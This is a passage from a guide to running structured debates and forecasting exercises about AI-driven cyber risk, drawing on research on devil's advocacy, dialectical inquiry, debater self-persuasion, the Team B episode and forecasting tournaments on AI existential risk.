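That answer weakens the order team's case more than the chaos team's. If the two years' counts are comparable, the number of exploited flaws has more than tripled and the share hasn't been steady. But they may not be comparable, because the 422 were all flaws published in 2025, while the 2026 figure may include older flaws that attackers only recently began to use. VulnCheck describes the share as stable, so it probably compares the years on some other basis. Neither team can settle this during the debate, so the adjudicators note it as something to look up.

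The order team has a stronger argument about the 217 repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of it holds up and part misreads the figures. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, so 217 is not the total number of repairs.

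The chaos team can fall back on the trend in the public part of the ledger. VulnCheck compared the ledger on 8 September and 2 November and found that Anthropic had made 4,613 more findings public, marked 1,668 more as duplicates, and marked only 15 more as fixed. The order team replies that a duplicate may be good news, because it can mean that someone else found the flaw and repaired it first. VulnCheck says this becomes more likely the longer a finding waits, but it is criticizing the delay.

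Cross-examination should also uncover cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. In the example, the teams find one in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand, and said human review was the bottleneck. The crux is whether AI can take over the checking. If it can, the backlog might shrink within months, but otherwise faster discovery will only make it longer. Both teams accept that the answer would weaken one of their cases. Finding cruxes is harder between people who actually disagree than between teams assigned to opposite sides.

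### The inject

After the break, the facilitator reads out an inject, a piece of new information that neither team has seen. This stops the teams from reciting prepared material and shows which arguments depend on circumstances that could easily change. The National AI Centre spends half of its one-hour exercise on injects, which facilitators keep hidden until they introduce them, one at a time and as written. A debate has less time for injects and probably needs only one.

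An inject can decide the debate by accident. News of a huge attack would make the order team look foolish, whatever the quality of its arguments. It is safer to write one that gives each side something to use. The fictional group hears this:

> It is April 2027. Half of newly exploited flaws are now attacked within 40 days of publication. In the same week, maintainers of several widely used open-source projects begin releasing fixes written and tested by AI systems.

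The teams confer for six minutes and then have five minutes each to respond. In the remaining four minutes, everyone writes down how confident they now are and what evidence would change their mind. This written step comes from *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), which proposes a tabletop exercise on AI-assisted influence campaigns. Its injects start with an ambiguous trigger, followed by apparent confirmation and pressure to react. At each stage, participants state their confidence, list alternative explanations and say what would change their assessment. The paper has no results showing that this improves people's judgment, but the step takes only a few minutes and the answers are useful later as candidate warning signs.

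In the example, the chaos team says that 40 days is too short for most organisations to test and install a repair, whoever wrote it. The order team says that the repairs will reach the programs that matter most. It then makes the better point that faster attackers may just be exploiting the same small fraction of flaws sooner. The chaos team had treated speed as evidence that this fraction would rise, so it now has to explain how one leads to the other. It suggests that short deadlines leave more systems unprotected, which makes more flaws worth exploiting. This is plausible, but the team has no data for it.

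### Swapping sides

The teams now swap positions for half an hour, with ten minutes to prepare, ten to speak and ten for questions. Each team must present the strongest version of the case it has just been attacking. It must also add at least one argument that its opponents missed, so that it doesn't just repeat what they said.

The teams swap sides so that people don't grow attached to the side a coin gave them, since there is some evidence that advocates come to believe their own case. The swap also brings out weaknesses that a team noticed earlier but had good reason to keep quiet about. The closest documented parallel is again the violet-teaming workshop. Its groups didn't face opponents, but in several instances later sessions led them to revise or reorder ideas from earlier ones. Batalis and colleagues argue that separate sessions would not have given them that opportunity.

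In the example, the former order team now has to argue for chaos, so it attacks the number it had favoured. An average across all software can hide trouble in one part of it. In Zero Day Clock's breakdown by type of technology, which begins in 2021, exploited flaws in web publishing tools and plugins have risen from 6.1 a month to 25.8, while those in operating systems have barely moved, from 6.9 to 7.3. Small businesses and local organisations often run websites on such tools and have nobody to maintain them. They could be in serious difficulty even while the overall share looked fine.

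The former chaos team, now arguing for order, questions how much danger the backlog represents. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. If other projects' reports are similar, many of the thousands still waiting require no fix, and the ledger overstates the danger. One project is limited evidence for that conclusion, and sorting out false reports also takes up maintainers' time. The team had this fact on its evidence sheet from the start but had no reason to mention it while arguing for chaos.

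### Who decides, and how?

An adjudicator can settle the debate by a vote, an expert panel or dice, or record the debate without naming a winner. The group should choose the method before the debate starts, so that a team that expects to lose under one method can't ask for another.

**A vote** is quick and involves everyone, but it mostly measures persuasion, so a fluent speaker with a weak case can win. In a group of twelve, eight of the voters have also just spent the morning on a team and may favour their own side. A vote makes more sense with a large audience, where the organisers can compare votes taken before and after the debate.

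**An expert panel** can check facts and notice when a confident claim about, say, bank regulation is wrong. But experts have forecasts of their own and may go easy on the side they already agreed with. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on what wargaming can teach people who use AI systems as judges, offers some evidence of how much the judging matters. In its tests of an exercise with AI referees, the dice were the same every time, so any change in the outcome had to come from the adjudication. The method of adjudication determined how often a judge disagreed with itself, and replacing the judge with another AI added about three points of disagreement. Human panels may behave differently, but the paper's remedy would suit them too. It recommends publishing an "adjudication statement", a paragraph that explains how the judging worked.

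Dice are useful when an argument depends on luck. If the teams can't agree whether a repair arrives before an attack, the panel can set the chance at 40 per cent, roll a ten-sided die and let the debate continue from the result. This keeps the adjudicator from choosing the outcome, although someone still has to set the odds. Dice are a poor way to end the debate because the roll doesn't depend on how good the arguments are.

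**A record without a winner** fits the purpose best. The National AI Centre says its exercises should bring out trade-offs and gaps in governance, not lead to a single correct outcome, and nobody in 2026 can know the correct outcome of a debate about 2027. But people often work harder when they can win something, so a group that worries about this could give a small prize for the argument that most surprised the panel.

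In the example, the three panellists grade each argument but don't name a winner. They adapt their grades from a template for board decisions in *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a proposal for red-teaming company strategies. The template grades assumptions as asserted, unknown or contradicted, and is presented without any claim of empirical validation. The panel adds "supported" because a debate also needs a grade for claims that the evidence backs.

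Each panellist grades alone for ten minutes before the panel compares grades. This prevents the most forceful panellist from deciding all the grades, and the panel records any disagreements. The panel also identifies who bears the burden. In the example, it is mostly the maintainers, who have to sort through reports they didn't ask for, and the owners of small websites. Without the panel's assessment, each team would leave with its own account of what the debate had established.

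### Forecasting again

Everyone now makes the private forecast again and adds a sentence on what changed it. Without both written numbers, the organisers would have to rely on people's impressions of whether the debate had changed their minds.

When 2027 is over, the group can score the forecasts with the Brier score. With *p* for the forecast and *o* for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

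A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

Suppose one participant gave a probability of 0.20 before the debate that the share would exceed 2 per cent, and 0.30 afterwards. If the share stays at or below 2 per cent, the participant's score goes from 0.04 to 0.09, which is worse by 0.05. If it exceeds 2 per cent, the score goes from 0.64 to 0.49, which is better by 0.15. Whether the change was wise depends on how likely the event really was. Call that chance *q*. The average improvement from moving is

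0.15*q* − 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.20*q* − 0.05

This is positive only if *q* is greater than 0.25, the midpoint between the two forecasts. For any pair of forecasts, the one closer to the true chance does better on average, because the average Brier score equals (*p* − *q*)² plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

But nobody observes *q*, and one outcome gives very little information about it. Suppose the true chance was exactly 0.30, so the participant moved to the perfect forecast. In seven cases out of ten, the share would still stay at or below 2 per cent, and the participant would then get a worse score for having moved. The average gain would be only 0.01 per question, so a group would need more than 300 separate questions of this kind to distinguish it clearly from luck.

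So the group shouldn't judge the debate by the 2027 result, and organisers shouldn't treat a large shift in the forecasts as a success, because people can move a long way in the wrong direction. The forecasts are more useful as an archive that the group can eventually learn from if it runs several debates a year and keeps the numbers. In the meantime, the participants' sentences about what moved them show which arguments mattered to them.

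### The written result

The facilitator drafts the record on a screen while everyone is still in the room, because people quickly forget who conceded what. The National AI Centre has facilitators finish by recording up to three priority issues and one to three actions the organisation could realistically start in the next few months, then send round a short summary. The record of a debate also needs the arguments that survived, the cruxes, and some warning signs with dates.

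In the example, the panel grades two arguments as supported. The first is that the number of exploited flaws has grown, though the participants can't tell whether it has doubled or tripled. The second is that repairs have fallen far behind reports in the part of Anthropic's work that outsiders can see. The order team's claim that the share has been steady gets two grades. It is supported by VulnCheck's statement, but the count of 422 makes it unknown as a comparison between years. The panel grades the claim that faster attacks will push the share above 2 per cent as asserted, and the claim that 217 is the total number of repairs as contradicted.

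The record lists two cruxes. One is whether AI can take over from people in checking reported flaws. The other is whether a shorter time to exploitation leads attackers to use more flaws or only the same ones sooner. For each crux, the record names someone who will look for evidence.

The group uses the warning signs to decide when to return to the question. Each sign has a date, because people rarely follow open-ended advice such as "watch the backlog". The levels below are invented, and a real group would set its own.

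| Check on | What to look at | Favours chaos | Favours order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger (217 in November 2026) | Fewer than 400 | More than 2,000 |
| 31 July 2027 | Median time from publication to exploitation in the first half of the year (80 days in 2026) | Under 50 days | 80 days or more |
| 30 September 2027 | Exploited flaws as a share of new ones so far in 2027 | Above 1.8 per cent | 1.4 per cent or less |

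If a result falls between the two levels, the group learns little from that check and waits for the next one. If the first two checks both favour chaos, the group should meet again in August instead of waiting for the end of the year.

The actions should make sense whichever team turns out to be right. The test is to ask each team whether it would regret the money if the other side's case came true. Disconnecting every old system from the internet fails this test, because it would be an expensive mistake if the order team was right. The fictional group, which works for a regional hospital network, chooses three actions that pass:

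- By the end of January, the head of IT lists every service that outsiders can reach from the internet, with the name of the person responsible for it.
- By the end of March, the same team automates routine software updates, so that a repair no longer waits weeks for someone to install it.
- In the next budget, the finance director sets aside money for the maintainers of two open-source programs that the hospitals couldn't do without.

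## Do people judge better when they are assigned a side?

In most experiments, groups produce better plans when some members have to argue against the others than when everyone looks for agreement. It is less clear that the advocates themselves judge better. People who argue for a side assigned at random come to believe in it a little more, and an hour of debate doesn't undo this. A debate between a chaos team and an order team could therefore improve the group's list of assumptions while slightly biasing its members' forecasts.

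### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Most of this evidence comes from business schools, where researchers have compared two ways of organising disagreement. The University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* describes one of them, devil's advocacy, in which a critic searches a plan for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The planners can then repair the plan or drop it.

Richard Mason brought dialectical inquiry into corporate planning with *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason wanted a technique that would expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and tried it at a company called RMK Abrasives. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes the company's top executives as split into two groups with almost completely contrary views of how to run it. The method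 has four steps:

1. The planners write down a plan and the assumptions that make it look sensible.
2. Someone builds a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions, using the same data.
3. The two sides meet in a structured debate, and each explains what the data mean if its assumptions are right.
4. The managers who have heard the debate write a new plan.

Mason presented both sides himself and showed that every figure, including profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives actually disagreed about the assumptions, though they had thought they were arguing about the figures.

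A debate between chaos and order resembles dialectical inquiry more than devil's advocacy, because each team has to offer a complete course of events based on the same evidence. If the order team only criticized the chaos team's story, nobody would have explained how card payments came back. But the debate differs from Mason's method in that a coin toss decides what a chaos team argues, whereas the executives at RMK believed in their plans. Mason's method also ends with a new plan that draws on both sides, while the proposition in a debate will turn out either true or false.

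### Assigned conflict against consensus

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus (ordinary discussion aimed at agreement). Judges who taught and researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. As Simko reports, the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups both scored higher than the consensus groups on both ratings, and the dialectical inquiry groups also scored higher than the devil's advocacy groups on the quality of their assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

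This is a drawback for an organisation that needs its staff to carry out the decision. The measure of quality is also limited, because the judges could tell whether a recommendation was well argued but not whether the company would have prospered by following it.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic plans. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups and reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decisions. This time the two conflict formats did equally well. With practice, groups made better decisions, worked faster and reacted better to the methods, so a group's first debate may not show how well the format can work.

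Conflict may help groups make better use of their members' abilities. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), conflict groups made better recommendations than their average member. According to Simko, they also did better than their best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average or best member.

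The finding about satisfaction is less secure. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of a written case. Sixteen groups of four undergraduates played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played for a day. Both were more satisfied with the conflict formats than with consensus, and many apparently found the structured debate exhilarating. The groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko count as better long-term positioning. This is generous, because a company can spend too much on factories, and only two groups of managers used each method.

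### Which format works better?

Researchers have argued about this for decades without settling it. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy took longer than dialectical inquiry but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. Valacich and Schwenk also favoured devil's advocacy in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, because groups using it considered more alternatives and chose better ones.

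Charles Schwenk used meta-analysis to combine the results of the earlier experiments statistically. A 1989 analysis found neither format superior. Schwenk's broader 1990 analysis also compared both with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive one recommended plan, and found that devil's advocacy had the clearer advantage over that approach. Valacich and Schwenk later interpreted the research as showing that both formats improve on the expert approach.

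A more recent review, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), counted 52 studies in the fifty years since Mason's. It leaves the same puzzle, because case and field studies support dialectical inquiry while experiments favour devil's advocacy.

This may be partly because many early experiments left out the debate. In one that Simko describes, Richard Cosier had 108 undergraduates each run a small simulated shop. Some received a plan with a counter-plan and others a plan with a critique, and the students with the critique earned more. But reading two contradictory documents alone is very different from having to defend one of them against questions. The field studies, however, had no comparison groups, and managers who have spent days on an exercise have a reason to call it useful.

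The evidence supports using a chaos team and an order team when the group wants two developed accounts of the future, but it doesn't show that two full cases are better than one case and a good critic. If the group only wants to find weaknesses in a response plan, a devil's advocate takes less work and is probably as good.

### Playing a dissenter and being one

All these formats rely on people who argue because someone told them to. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that this could replace real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. The participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low payment. In some versions, "person B" agreed too. In others, B argued for a high payment,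 using the same words whether B was sincere or the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view instead of considering the case from new angles.

The participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have been the problem. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

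Even a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position did worse. Perhaps people stop taking an argument seriously once they know someone was assigned to make it, or they feel that hearing it out is enough.

Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found that a real difference of opinion reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did, and that people's confidence in their choice explained much of the effect. They studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three where either everyone preferred the same option or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy.

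None of these experiments had two whole teams arguing sides assigned by lot, with every participant aware of the assignment. A chaos-and-order debate has no sincere majority that can politely ignore a lone role-player, and the members of each team must answer questions about their case. That may make people engage more, but it could also turn the whole event into a game.

Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting people who already disagree. The private forecasts at the start will show whether they do. If all twelve participants give the proposition about a 15 per cent chance, assigning six of them to argue otherwise won't create the kind of disagreement that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied.

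Groups that disagree also need someone to help combine their views. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues tested 48 groups of four students. Dissent led the groups to consider more perspectives, and pausing to recap the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. In a chaos-and-order debate, a facilitator could take two minutes after cross-examination to state what each team has conceded.

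### What arguing does to the advocate

The best evidence on how arguing for an assigned side affects people comes from competitive debating. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Each debate had two teams of two people on each side of the motion. A random draw assigned the sides, and the debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare without looking anything up. They answered questions before learning the motion, just before the debate, and again after about an hour of argument.

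One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK, which would help the side attacking free movement. They also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the other debates held at the same time. This measured their confidence in the case separately from their confidence in their own speaking. They could win money for accurate answers.

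The two sides started with the same average beliefs about the facts. By the time the speeches began, they differed by about seven percentage points, so being randomly assigned a side and preparing for 15 minutes had created the gap.

| Gap in average answers | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two assigned sides, on facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Between the two assigned sides, on who would win the other debates (online tournaments only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
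| Between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't, on facts | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |

The debate itself didn't reliably bring the two sides' views back together. The small changes in the first two rows could be chance, although the study could have missed a modest narrowing. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since they could name 25 per cent more arguments for the other side afterwards, but they didn't change their beliefs much in response. About 80 per cent of the factual gap remained the next day.

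The last row is more encouraging. Random sides forced many people to argue against their own politics, and the political gap shrank during the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their side, and the debates did not reinforce party loyalties. AI pessimists and optimists who land on mixed teams might likewise move closer together, even as the chaos and order teams drift apart. That is a guess, but it is a good reason to mix the teams.

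Experienced debaters showed about half the usual shift in their factual beliefs, but the full usual shift in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Adjudicators at the online tournaments predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the effect occurs even in a community that knows about it.

Averaged over all three outcomes, including a charity donation that changed very little, the effects were about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. They also varied widely by topic. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but close to zero on other motions.

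### Swapping sides and choosing forecasters

Debaters had come up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. People seem to forget that they have more arguments for one side because they looked for them.

Swapping sides makes people look for the arguments they missed, so it should correct part of the bias. But the tournaments don't test this, because debaters never argued the same motion from both sides. Factual beliefs account for a small share of the effect, which suggests that a swap wouldn't remove all of it. People might also lean towards whichever side they argued last.

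Research on business planning gives some support for having teams swap sides. Chanin and Simko proposed "dialectical exchange", in which two subgroups each develop a plan and then argue for the other's. In Simko's later experiments with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, this format and ordinary dialectical inquiry both outperformed consensus. The two formats differed little in performance, but groups that exchanged plans perceived significantly less conflict. Simko didn't measure whether the exchange made anyone's beliefs more accurate, so the evidence that swapping reduces conflict is stronger than the evidence that it improves forecasts.

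Handing out the evidence before the coin toss may also help. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious court case. Those who knew their side before reading the case materials disagreed more about what settlement was fair than those who learned it afterwards. A replication published in 2019 found an effect about half as large, but still considerable. A chaos-and-order group could read its two pages of evidence in silence before the toss, without any extra work.

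As for who should forecast, the tournaments point to the adjudicators. They answered the same factual questions as the online debaters but had no side to defend, and they were slightly more accurate. The size of this advantage takes a little working out, because the prize was a lottery. With *r* for the percentage a person gave and *R* for the truth (1 or 0), the chance of winning was

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

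The probability of winning was one minus the Brier score. Adjudicators won with an average probability of 0.693, so their average Brier score was 0.307. Debaters won with a probability of 0.656 when the prize was small and 0.653 when it was large, which gives scores of 0.344 and 0.347. The adjudicators' advantage was about 0.04.

Both groups scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent to every question, which shows that being neutral does not make up for a lack of knowledge. The questions concerned obscure statistics that nobody could look up, so the result is weak evidence of how well adjudicators would forecast an AI incident.

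The advocates' forecasts are still useful. One side's answers averaged about three points below the adjudicators' and the other side's about six points above, so averaging the forecasts of equal-sized teams should cancel most of the bias. A group should report the adjudicators' average separately from the teams' average, and be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on only one team's forecasts.

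Organisers with four people on each team can't reliably measure the bias in their own debate by comparing the teams' final forecasts. Individual answers in the tournaments had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the gap between two teams of four would typically vary by about 20 points through chance alone. Comparing how far each person moved from their own first forecast reduces the noise, but a group would still need to pool many debates to see an effect of seven points.

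### Team A and Team B

The best-known case of setting two teams against each other took place in American intelligence. In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted independent experts to see the same secret data and write a competing assessment. William Colby, then director of the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the exercise in 1976.

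The government's own analysts, Team A, wrote their yearly estimate. Three outside panels wrote rival estimates of Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The panel on strategic aims caused most of the controversy and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, Daniel Graham and Paul Wolfowitz. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. No panel of people with a more relaxed view took part.

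Team B concluded that the agencies had counted weapons and neglected intentions, and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It thought those leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's specific claims about weapons held up badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed a system for detecting American submarines without relying on sound, although there was no evidence of a working one. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, reviewed the weapons claims one by one and judged almost all of them wrong.

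Team A's side was also inaccurate. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Those estimates had become gloomier from 1976, and people still disagree about how far Team B was responsible.

Pipes defended the exercise for the rest of his life. He argued that nobody had asked Team B for a balanced view, because its job was to make a case that the agencies had ignored. He also thought the critics had focused on bomber numbers and missed the main point about Soviet strategy. After the Cold War, he cited Warsaw Pact documents from Polish archives as proof that Soviet plans had called for using nuclear weapons in a European war.

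This defence has some force, since the agencies did need someone to question their assumptions about Soviet thinking. But a plan to use nuclear weapons doesn't show that leaders expected to win with them. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the leadership was deterred.

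The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the episode in 1978 and criticised the narrow choice of outsiders. The contest had also been uneven, because fairly junior CIA analysts faced senior, well-known opponents. By then the findings had leaked to the press, and people who wanted more military spending could cite an advocate's case as if it were an independent estimate.

Team B's members were sincere, which Nemeth's experiments suggest should have made them better at provoking thought. But the way they were selected had largely settled their conclusions. If a randomly chosen chaos team looks hard for a path to disaster and finds only a weak one, the group has learned something. The group learns much less when a team of committed pessimists finds a path, because they would probably have found one whatever the evidence.

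A better approach is to invite sincere pessimists and optimists, record their forecasts, and then assign the sides by coin flip. The group keeps its real disagreement, but nobody can predict a team's case from its members' reputations. Requiring each team to name a fact that would make it give up an argument would also have exposed the reasoning about submarines, which even a lack of evidence couldn't weaken. The written record should keep each team's case separate from the group's forecasts, in case someone leaks the record.

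### From business cases to AI risk

The task given to the groups is probably a bigger weakness in the business research than the use of students. The groups chose a strategy for a company with known products and competitors, and judges could compare their work with an established idea of good management. Nobody has a comparable standard for judging whether hospitals would cope with a new kind of AI-assisted attack. Fjermestad notes that the experimental groups were mostly students, but the 1989 study found the same advantage over consensus among middle managers.

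The experiments also measured things other than forecasts: judges rated recommendations and assumptions, and the business games tracked profits and spending. The tournaments did score probabilities against the truth, and people without an assigned side did slightly better. So there is fair evidence that assigning sides would help a group find the assumptions behind its views on AI risk, but very little that it would help the group estimate the proposition's probability accurately.

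Participants in AI debates may also have more at stake than students, who can drop a case about a manufacturing company when the class ends. Someone who works for an AI company, or has spent years warning about one, may find it hard to argue the other side in front of colleagues and even harder to concede a point. Fjermestad adds that leadership plays a part in the field studies but is missing from the experiments. In a real ministry or company, people will watch how the most senior person reacts before they say what they think.

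An organisation that runs these exercises regularly could test whether they work for its own questions. It could give the same scenario and evidence to 24 small groups. Half would hold the debate, and half would have an ordinary discussion of the same length. Judges who don't know which method a group used would rate its list of assumptions. Brodbeck and colleagues found differences with only 12 groups for each method, so a large government department could manage this within a year. Testing whether the debates also improved forecasts would take many more propositions and a longer wait for the outcomes.

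## What happens when people who already disagree about AI risk debate it?

People who already disagree about AI risk mostly keep disagreeing, even when they have months to talk and can explain each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a large tournament in 2022 and again in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Participants defended their own views about the rest of the century, so neither project shows how assigned teams would behave when debating a proposition that will be resolved next year. But the second project produced a way to measure cruxes that chaos and order teams could use.

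### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and good reasons could win prizes.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, and those who came closest scored best.

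Superforecasters were better at this, and in both groups the people with high scores tended to expect less risk. That could mean the less worried participants had better judgment, though Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

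The final median forecasts on AI came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| By 2100, AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10 per cent of people die within five years) | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people are left) | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and faced little risk of being proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.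 This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since someone could have good reasons to expect modest changes by 2024 and a disaster by 2070.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was still six times as high, compared with about nine times before. So the teams should still have plenty to argue about when a scenario fixes the level of AI capability.

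Forecasts this small also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that. This is another reason to avoid propositions that everyone considers very unlikely.

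### Did the tournament have the right people?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes several of the tournament's critics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and thought they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird wrote that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on.

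Other participants made similar complaints under the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded, and feeling no connection to a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, which could also be a problem in a contest between chaos and order teams.

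The institute says its sample included well-published AI researchers from top industrial and academic laboratories, along with graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. McCluskey's criticism of the participants' expertise may therefore be accurate for one team but not for the whole sample. The complaint about thin discussion is harder to dismiss. The institute designed its next project partly to test these criticisms.

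### Eight weeks with an opponent

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. It recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven made up the "concerned" group of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group, so it probably included people who could make the case for AI risk.

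Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for the cruxes of their disagreement, usually with a moderator.

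After the debate, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent.

Even the drop to 20 per cent had a lot to do with the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding more seriously to AI than they had expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that spring, and regulators were starting to pay attention.

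Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and their summaries of the other side's case largely matched what that side had written. Most people in both groups said they were satisfied with the other group, though some still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

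The two groups reasoned differently about which outcome needed explaining. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said the sceptics listed everything that has to go wrong before humanity dies out and multiplied the probabilities. The concerned group did the same with everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Four steps with a 50 per cent chance each give about 6 per cent, so the sceptics' method makes extinction look unlikely and the concerned group's method makes survival look unlikely.

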